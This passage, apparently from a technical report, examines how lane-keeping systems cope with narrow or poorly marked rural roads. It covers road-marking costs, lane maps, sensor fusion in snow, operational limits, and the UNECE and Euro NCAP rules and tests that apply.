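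A car 1.9 metres wide whose system assumes 3.6-metre lanes may show few problems at first when moved to rural roads with 2.8-metre lanes. The patented program searches for lines from about 0.7 to 3 metres on each side of the camera, and the narrower lane's lines are 1.4 metres away. But if one line is missing, the program places it using the 3.6-metre width, which puts the lane's centre 0.4 metres off.

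Changing the lane-width setting to 2.8 metres removes that error, but other parts of the system may still use the old width. If the system calculated its camera height from lane width, it would have got 1.67 metres on these roads instead of the correct 1.3, and estimated that a vehicle 40 metres ahead was 51 metres away. Changing the width only in the lane-finding module would not correct this.

With the lane width set to 2.8 metres, the car would drive 0.4 metres too far left on a motorway when only the left line is visible. It is safer to measure the width wherever both lines are visible and use 2.8 metres only as a fallback on rural roads. A learned system may have no width setting to change, so the team would have to collect rural recordings, retrain the system and check it on both kinds of road.

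Even a perfect width setting doesn't restore the old safety margin. The car had 0.85 metres to spare on each side and now has 0.45, so a detector that was accurate enough before may no longer be. The system may also refuse to steer at all, as the 2017 BMW often did in lanes only slightly narrower. The team therefore has to repeat most of its tests:

| Test again | Reason |
|---|---|
| Detection with a centre line only, with worn paint and with none | Two visible lines may be the exception |
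| Width estimate and missing-line fallback, from 2.6 to 3.2 m | Real lanes won't all be 2.8 m wide |
| Camera height and distances to other vehicles | They may depend on the old width |
| Position in the lane, including with oncoming traffic | The margin has almost halved |
| Warnings and handover to the driver | A drifting car reaches the line in about half the time |
| Sharp bends, crests and junctions | Rural roads have more of them |
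| Night, rain, snow and road works | Paint, surface and temporary markings differ |
| The original 3.6 m roads, and the change from one kind to the other | A new setting or retraining may have made them worse |

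## Changing the road, mapping it or limiting where the system drives

When a car can't cope with worn paint or a 2.8-metre lane, the road authority can repaint or widen the road, a mapping company can record where the lane runs, or the manufacturer can keep the system switched off there. All three can be alternatives to new software, because they leave the structured-road assumption in the program and try to make it true wherever the program uses it. They differ in who pays and how they fail.

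### What makes a line easy to detect

The width of a painted line matters because a distant line covers few pixels in the camera image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 10-centimetre line appears 2.5 pixels wide at 40 metres. A 15-centimetre line appears equally wide at 60 metres. At 108 km/h, the extra 20 metres give the system two-thirds of a second more time.

Contrast between the markings and the road surface also matters. On pale concrete, road crews increase it by painting a black stripe beside the white one, since widening the white stripe doesn't help.

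At night, a line's brightness depends on how well tiny glass beads in the paint reflect headlight beams back toward the car. This retroreflection is measured in millicandelas per square metre per lux (mcd for short). If bare asphalt returns 15 mcd, a good line at 150 mcd is ten times as bright as the road, and a worn one at 50 mcd is only about three times as bright. Rain covers the beads with water, which reflects much of the light away from the car. By day the beads make little difference, so a line can pass a night-time test and still be hard to see on concrete at noon.

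The Florida recordings of production cars support the case for better paint, but in the Dutch test narrow lanes seem to have caused car Y more trouble than dull lines did. Neither study repainted a road and drove it again, which would directly measure the effect of an extra 5 centimetres or 50 mcd.

American rules set a low minimum for line reflectivity. A 2022 Federal Highway Administration rule gave road agencies until September 2026 to adopt a method for keeping lines at or above 50 mcd in dry conditions on roads with speed limits of 35 mph (56 km/h) or more. It recommends 100 mcd where the limit is at least 70 mph. Agencies may exclude roads with fewer than 6,000 vehicles a day, including many rural roads. The 2023 edition of the national manual on signs and markings allows ordinary lines to be 4 to 6 inches (10 to 15 centimetres) wide, and its part on automated vehicles favours 6 inches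 on freeways.

A 2019 EU directive requires member states to consider how well drivers and driver-assistance systems can read the markings on major roads, but it sets no minimum width or brightness. The European Union Road Federation, an industry body, recommends lines 15 centimetres wide that return 150 mcd when dry and 35 mcd when wet. The dry figure is three times the American minimum.

### What a kilometre costs

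Prices depend on the material, the size of the contract and the cost of closing a lane, but the calculation is always the same:

annual cost per km = metres of line per km × price per metre / years the line lasts

A two-lane road with solid edge lines and a centre line of 3-metre dashes and 9-metre gaps has 2,250 metres of painted line per kilometre. At an assumed €1 a metre, repainting costs €2,250 per kilometre, or €1,125 a year if the paint lasts two years. Widening the lines from 10 to 15 centimetres takes 50% more material but the same crew and lane closure. If material makes up 40% of the price, the extra width adds €450 per kilometre to each repainting.

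Paint alone can't widen a narrow lane. Widening two lanes from 2.8 to 3.2 metres takes 800 square metres of new surface per kilometre. At an assumed €100 per square metre, this costs €80,000, excluding land, drainage and bridges, or about 36 times the cost of repainting.

Bertozzi and colleagues warned in 2000 that changing the infrastructure could become "cumbersome and extremely expensive" on large road networks. This applies much better to rebuilding roads than to maintaining their paint. At the prices assumed here, widening 100,000 kilometres of road would cost €8 billion, while painting wider lines on the same network would add €22.5 million a year to a repainting bill of about €113 million, most of which the authority would have to pay anyway.

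They made an exception for vehicles that repeat a fixed route, such as public transport, and for a small part of the network, such as a highway reserved for automatic vehicles. Repainting a 12-kilometre bus route every year would cost €27,000 on the same assumptions, which may be less than it would cost to develop and test a detector for worn paint.

Taxpayers usually pay for road markings, while carmakers benefit for free. But repainting a line also helps human drivers on wet nights and older cars that no longer get software updates, whereas improving one manufacturer's detector does not. Repainting doesn't help when snow covers the line.

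### Replacing paint with a stored lane

A lane map stores the lane's centre line or boundaries as a chain of coordinates. The car works out its position and heading, then shifts and rotates the stored points to find where the lane is relative to the car. Worn paint or a truck blocking the view doesn't affect the stored shape. The map can also include lane widths, exits and the radius of a bend that a crest hides from the camera.

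The drawback is that any error in the car's estimated position or heading becomes an error in the lane estimate. If the car is half a metre farther left than it calculates, the whole lane estimate is off by half a metre. A heading error of half a degree shifts the estimated lane by 0.35 metres at a distance of 40 metres. A position error along the road is harmless on a straight road but not at a bend. If a car at the start of a 200-metre-radius bend places itself 5 metres too far back, it misplaces the lane by 0.7 metres at 30 metres ahead.

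Ordinary satellite positioning can be off by several metres, so a car that steers by a map usually also needs to match signs, posts, kerbs or buildings against their stored positions. These landmarks may be scarce on country roads, where the painted markings are often poor too.

An outdated map is more dangerous than a missing one. If road works move a lane 1.5 metres sideways, the map still shows the old lane, with a smooth curve and a sensible width. A car can detect the change by comparing the map with the paint. But if it is using the map because the paint has disappeared, it needs other evidence, such as a kerb or the paths of other vehicles.

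Frequent updates reduce the problem but do not remove it. If 1% of a 100,000-kilometre network changes each year, about 500 kilometres of the map are wrong on average with yearly surveys, and about 42 kilometres with monthly surveys.

Carmakers usually pay for such maps and pass the cost on to buyers, sometimes through a subscription. The total cost depends on the length of road mapped, so the cost per car is lower for large fleets. If surveying and updating cost €50 per kilometre a year, the whole network would cost €5 million a year, which is €5 per car for a fleet of a million and €1,000 per car for a fleet of 5,000. Maps make most sense for a large fleet on roads where no affordable amount of paint would help. Even a rough map can be useful, as MIT's car showed in the 2007 race.

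### Combining the map with paint and traffic

A car can use both a map and its sensors. A master's thesis by Elster and Henrysson at Chalmers University of Technology, with supervisors from Volvo's truck business, tested this combination on snowy roads. The thesis models the road as a chain of five clothoids, each about 40 metres long. The program uses painted markings, the map, the trails of vehicles ahead, road edges and barriers.

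The program gives each source a standard deviation that grows with the distance p in metres:

lane markings: (0.1 + 0.00012p²)/c²

map: 0.8 + p/20

Here c is the detector's confidence, from 0 to 1. At 50 metres, a line detected with full confidence has a standard deviation of 0.4 metres, compared with 3.3 metres for the map, so the line has far more influence. If the confidence falls to 0.5, the line's standard deviation rises to 1.6 metres. At that confidence, the map has more influence than the line beyond about 110 metres, provided the camera still detects a line that far away.

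The program also checks the map against its current estimate of the road. It rejects the map if the two are too far apart sideways at any point, or if their directions differ too much on average. This check protects against outdated maps. But if a false line has already shifted the estimate, the check could reject a correct map that would have helped fix the error.

Elster and Henrysson tested the program on recordings from a highway and from rural roads. The errors below are root mean square errors in the position of the road's centre line:

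| Recording | Evidence available | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Highway in good conditions | Nearly everything except barriers | Under 0.7 m, even 150 m ahead |
| Snowy road 1 | Mostly the left line; little map data, no vehicle trails | Several metres at 150 m |
| Snowy road 2 | Similar paint; much more map data, some vehicle trails | Under 2 m at 150 m |
| Snowy road 3 | Lines and edges almost covered; no map or traffic | Over 1 m even beside the vehicle, and several metres farther ahead |
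| Snowy road 4 | Mostly the left line; map data in the second half | Under 2 m at 150 m |

On the highway, using the map and the other vehicles barely changed the error within 50 metres but reduced it farther ahead. On a well-marked road, they therefore seem mainly useful for preparing for the next bend. In another test, on a rural road, the program used only the trail of a vehicle 40 to 90 metres ahead. The error stayed fairly steady up to 80 metres and then grew.

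Traffic can also mislead the program, because a vehicle ahead may change lanes or take an exit. On the highway, the program assigned more than 99% of vehicle observations to the right lane, but it rejected many trails that didn't match the road.

The snow results are less certain than they look in the table. Elster and Henrysson had no surveyed centre line, so they reconstructed one from the vehicle's movement and the camera's distances to the lines. They used the last measured lane width where one line was missing. So the reference for the snowy roads depended on the same scarce paint and on a constant width. The program also assumes a flat road and doesn't model exits or junctions. The results support using a map when some paint remains. But the program couldn't estimate the road reliably when it was fully covered and there was neither a map nor traffic to follow.

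### Turning "clear markings" into limits

The third remedy, limiting where the system drives, requires no repainting or mapping. A manufacturer can exclude a stretch of road as soon as it learns that the system fails there, even if nobody knows why. Drivers can't use the function on excluded roads, and the BMW tests around Valencia suggest that this affects rural drivers most.

For this to work, the limits have to be testable. A driver can judge whether lines are "clearly marked", as Rivian requires, but two engineers may disagree about the same worn line. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers supervised driving, defines system boundaries as "verifiable or measurable limits or conditions". For a car on main roads, they might look like this, with v as the speed in metres per second:

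| Condition | Switch on only if | Hand back control if | How the car can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of both lines | At least 4 seconds of travel ahead (100 m at 90 km/h) | Less than 3 seconds (75 m at 90 km/h) | Farthest reliable camera detection |
| Lane width | 3.0 to 4.2 m | Below 2.8 m or above 4.4 m | Camera measurement 5 to 10 m ahead, plus a map |
| Bend radius | At least v²/2 (313 m at 90 km/h) | Below v²/2.5 (250 m at 90 km/h) and the car can't slow in time | Map or camera ahead; speed and rate of turn in the bend |
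| Speed | Up to 100 km/h | Above 110 km/h | Wheel-speed sensors |

These numbers are only an example, and a manufacturer would have to base its own on tests. The 3-second exit limit is only slightly longer than the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, so a cautious designer would choose a longer one. Because the limits are in seconds, the car can also respond to fog by slowing down before it has to hand over control. At 50 km/h, it needs only 56 metres of visibility to meet the entry limit.

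The entry limits are stricter than the exit limits to stop the system from switching on and off repeatedly. The two lower width limits are 0.2 metres apart, which is enough to absorb the error of about 0.1 metres that half a degree of pitch causes close to the car.

A width measured 5 metres ahead is accurate but comes too late for a warning, since a car at 90 km/h covers that distance in 0.2 seconds. A map or a road-works sign has to provide the advance notice. The radius check also comes too late, because dividing the speed by the rate of turn gives the radius accurately, but only once the car is in the bend. Slowing from 90 to 72 km/h at a gentle 1.5 m/s² takes 75 metres, so the car needs warning of the bend at least that far ahead.

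The visibility check is the least trustworthy, because a detector that mistakes a tar seam for paint will report a clearly visible line. A list of approved roads adds a check that doesn't depend on the camera. The list can go out of date like any map, but a stretch with road works could be taken off it until somebody has driven that stretch again.

UN experts are drafting a road category that a car could easily look up in a map. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), a regulation tracker's summary of a May draft, describes a "highway-like road" as one with at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, a physical barrier between directions and no level crossings or junctions. None of these criteria concerns paint, lane width or curvature, so a road could qualify even if its lines had worn away.

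### What the UN rules require when the lane is lost

UNECE, the UN Economic Commission for Europe, hosts the forum that writes these vehicle rules. The EU, Japan and many other countries apply them, while the United States has its own system. Three of the rules cover cars that keep themselves in a lane:

| Rule | Driver's task | If the system reaches its limit or loses the lane |
|---|---|---|
| No 79, steering assistance | Keep hold of the wheel | Warn by light, and by sound or vibration, if a front tyre starts to cross the line |
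| No 171, supervised driving | Supervise throughout | Notify the driver and end assistance in a controllable way, without a sudden loss of steering |
| No 157, automated lane keeping | Be ready to take over on request | Ask the driver to take over, and stop the car if they don't |

Regulation 79 tests lane keeping on a dry bend with markings in good condition on both sides. Following the bend must require 80% to 90% of the maximum sideways acceleration the manufacturer declared. The test shows whether the car can steer as hard as the manufacturer claims, but it doesn't cover worn paint or a missing line.

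Regulation 171 relies more on the manufacturer's own analysis. The manufacturer must describe the system's limits and how it detects them, and UNECE combines an audit of those documents with track tests, public-road tests and monitoring after sale. Within those limits, the car must not cross a line unintentionally at any sideways acceleration up to a maximum that the manufacturer chooses. For cars, this maximum may not exceed 3 m/s², which corresponds to a bend with a radius of 208 metres at 90 km/h. There is no minimum for the chosen value, but the system must be able to slow down for bends.

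The weak point is an error that the system doesn't notice. Regulation 171 requires a system only to "aim to" detect its limits, a phrase used for requirements that may not always be achievable. If the system can't detect a particular limit, the manufacturer has to convince the approval authority that this doesn't make it unsafe. Someone therefore has to consider undetected failures in advance, though the quality of the argument will depend on how well the authority understands lane detection. The system must also warn the driver with "appropriate lead time" as the car approaches a limit, but the regulation doesn't specify how many seconds.

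The rules for automated lane keeping are stricter because the driver doesn't have to watch the road. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), which describes the system as being in "primary control of the vehicle", originally allowed it only up to 60 km/h, on roads with a barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the amended version in force since January 2023, raised the maximum to 130 km/h. Its tests cover different speeds and curvatures, with other vehicles nearby.

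Under Regulation 157, if the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car normally waits at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop by itself. At 130 km/h it travels 361 metres in that time. It then has to stay in its lane or, if the markings aren't visible, follow a suitable path based on the road and the traffic. A system that relies only on the markings it can see at that moment can't do the latter, so the regulation in effect requires another source of lane information.

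According to GlobalAutoRegs, an April 2026 proposal would allow hands-off driving with supervised systems on highway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. Another proposal, which went forward for a vote in June, extends hands-off driving and manoeuvres that the car starts itself. Norway's representative objected that this may bring supervised systems too close to automated ones, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The objection seems sound for lane detection, because a driver whose hands are off the wheel needs more time to correct an error.

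*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the UN forum adopted common safety requirements and a shared validation method for fully automated driving in June 2026. Sidley, a law firm, explains that a draft of the global rules required manufacturers to describe the operational design domain, including road type and condition, speed limits, weather and lighting. A manufacturer could meet that requirement with a table of limits like the one above, but probably not with just the words "clear markings".

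### What Euro NCAP tests

Euro NCAP rates new cars for buyers. No law requires its tests, but manufacturers try hard to pass them. Its *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions Protocol* (2026) tests emergency steering with lane centring switched off. In the road-edge test, the car travels at 50 to 100 km/h while drifting towards grass or gravel, and its front wheel may go no more than 10 centimetres over the edge.

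The track's lane is 3.5 to 3.7 metres wide, and its surface is dry, with no large dips, cracks or reflective studs near the car's path. The slope along the road is at most 1%. Standard tests take place in even daylight, without strong shadows or driving into low sun. Euro NCAP's *Test Protocol* (2017) specified the same lane width and nearly the same surface and light, so these conditions have hardly changed in nine years.

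The 2026 version adds points for coping with different markings, bad weather, darkness and glare. In the road-edge test these four conditions share half a point out of the protocol's 20, so a manufacturer gains few points by making its system work on worn paint. The evidence comes mostly from the manufacturer's own driving data, although Euro NCAP may ask for a test of unusual markings or darkness. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) sets out laboratory conditions for lane departures only where another vehicle is oncoming or overtaking.

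Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2026) tests continuous steering separately, on an S-bend in a fully marked lane. The two turns have radii of 787 and 374 metres, with clothoids leading into and out of each. The car drives the bend at 60, 80, 100 and 130 km/h. It earns half a point instead of a full one if it crosses a line in the second turn but steers back.

On a level track, the tighter turn needs a sideways acceleration of 2.1 m/s² at 100 km/h and 3.5 m/s² at 130 km/h. Regulation 171 sets a maximum of 3 m/s², so a car approved under that rule would have to slow to about 120 km/h to stay in its lane, which the test allows. The S-bend is a demanding test of steering at motorway speed, but it has no narrow lane, crest or missing line, and its turns are much gentler than the bends under 200 metres in radius where road tests found most trouble.

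Euro NCAP comes closest to testing lost lane detection when it covers a sensor. The *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) requires the laboratory to block each camera, radar or lidar in turn, and also to cover half of each camera's or lidar's view. If this happens while the system is steering, the system earns most of the points for switching off within two minutes and the rest for showing a warning within five. A manufacturer can also earn the points by proving that the car drives just as well without that sensor.

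Two minutes may be acceptable for dirt that builds up slowly on a camera, but a car that loses its lane at 100 km/h can cross the line in under two seconds. The protocol also gives 2.5 points out of 100 for driver engagement to systems that use sound or vibration when assistance drops. Neither test covers how a car responds when its camera works but the lane markings end.
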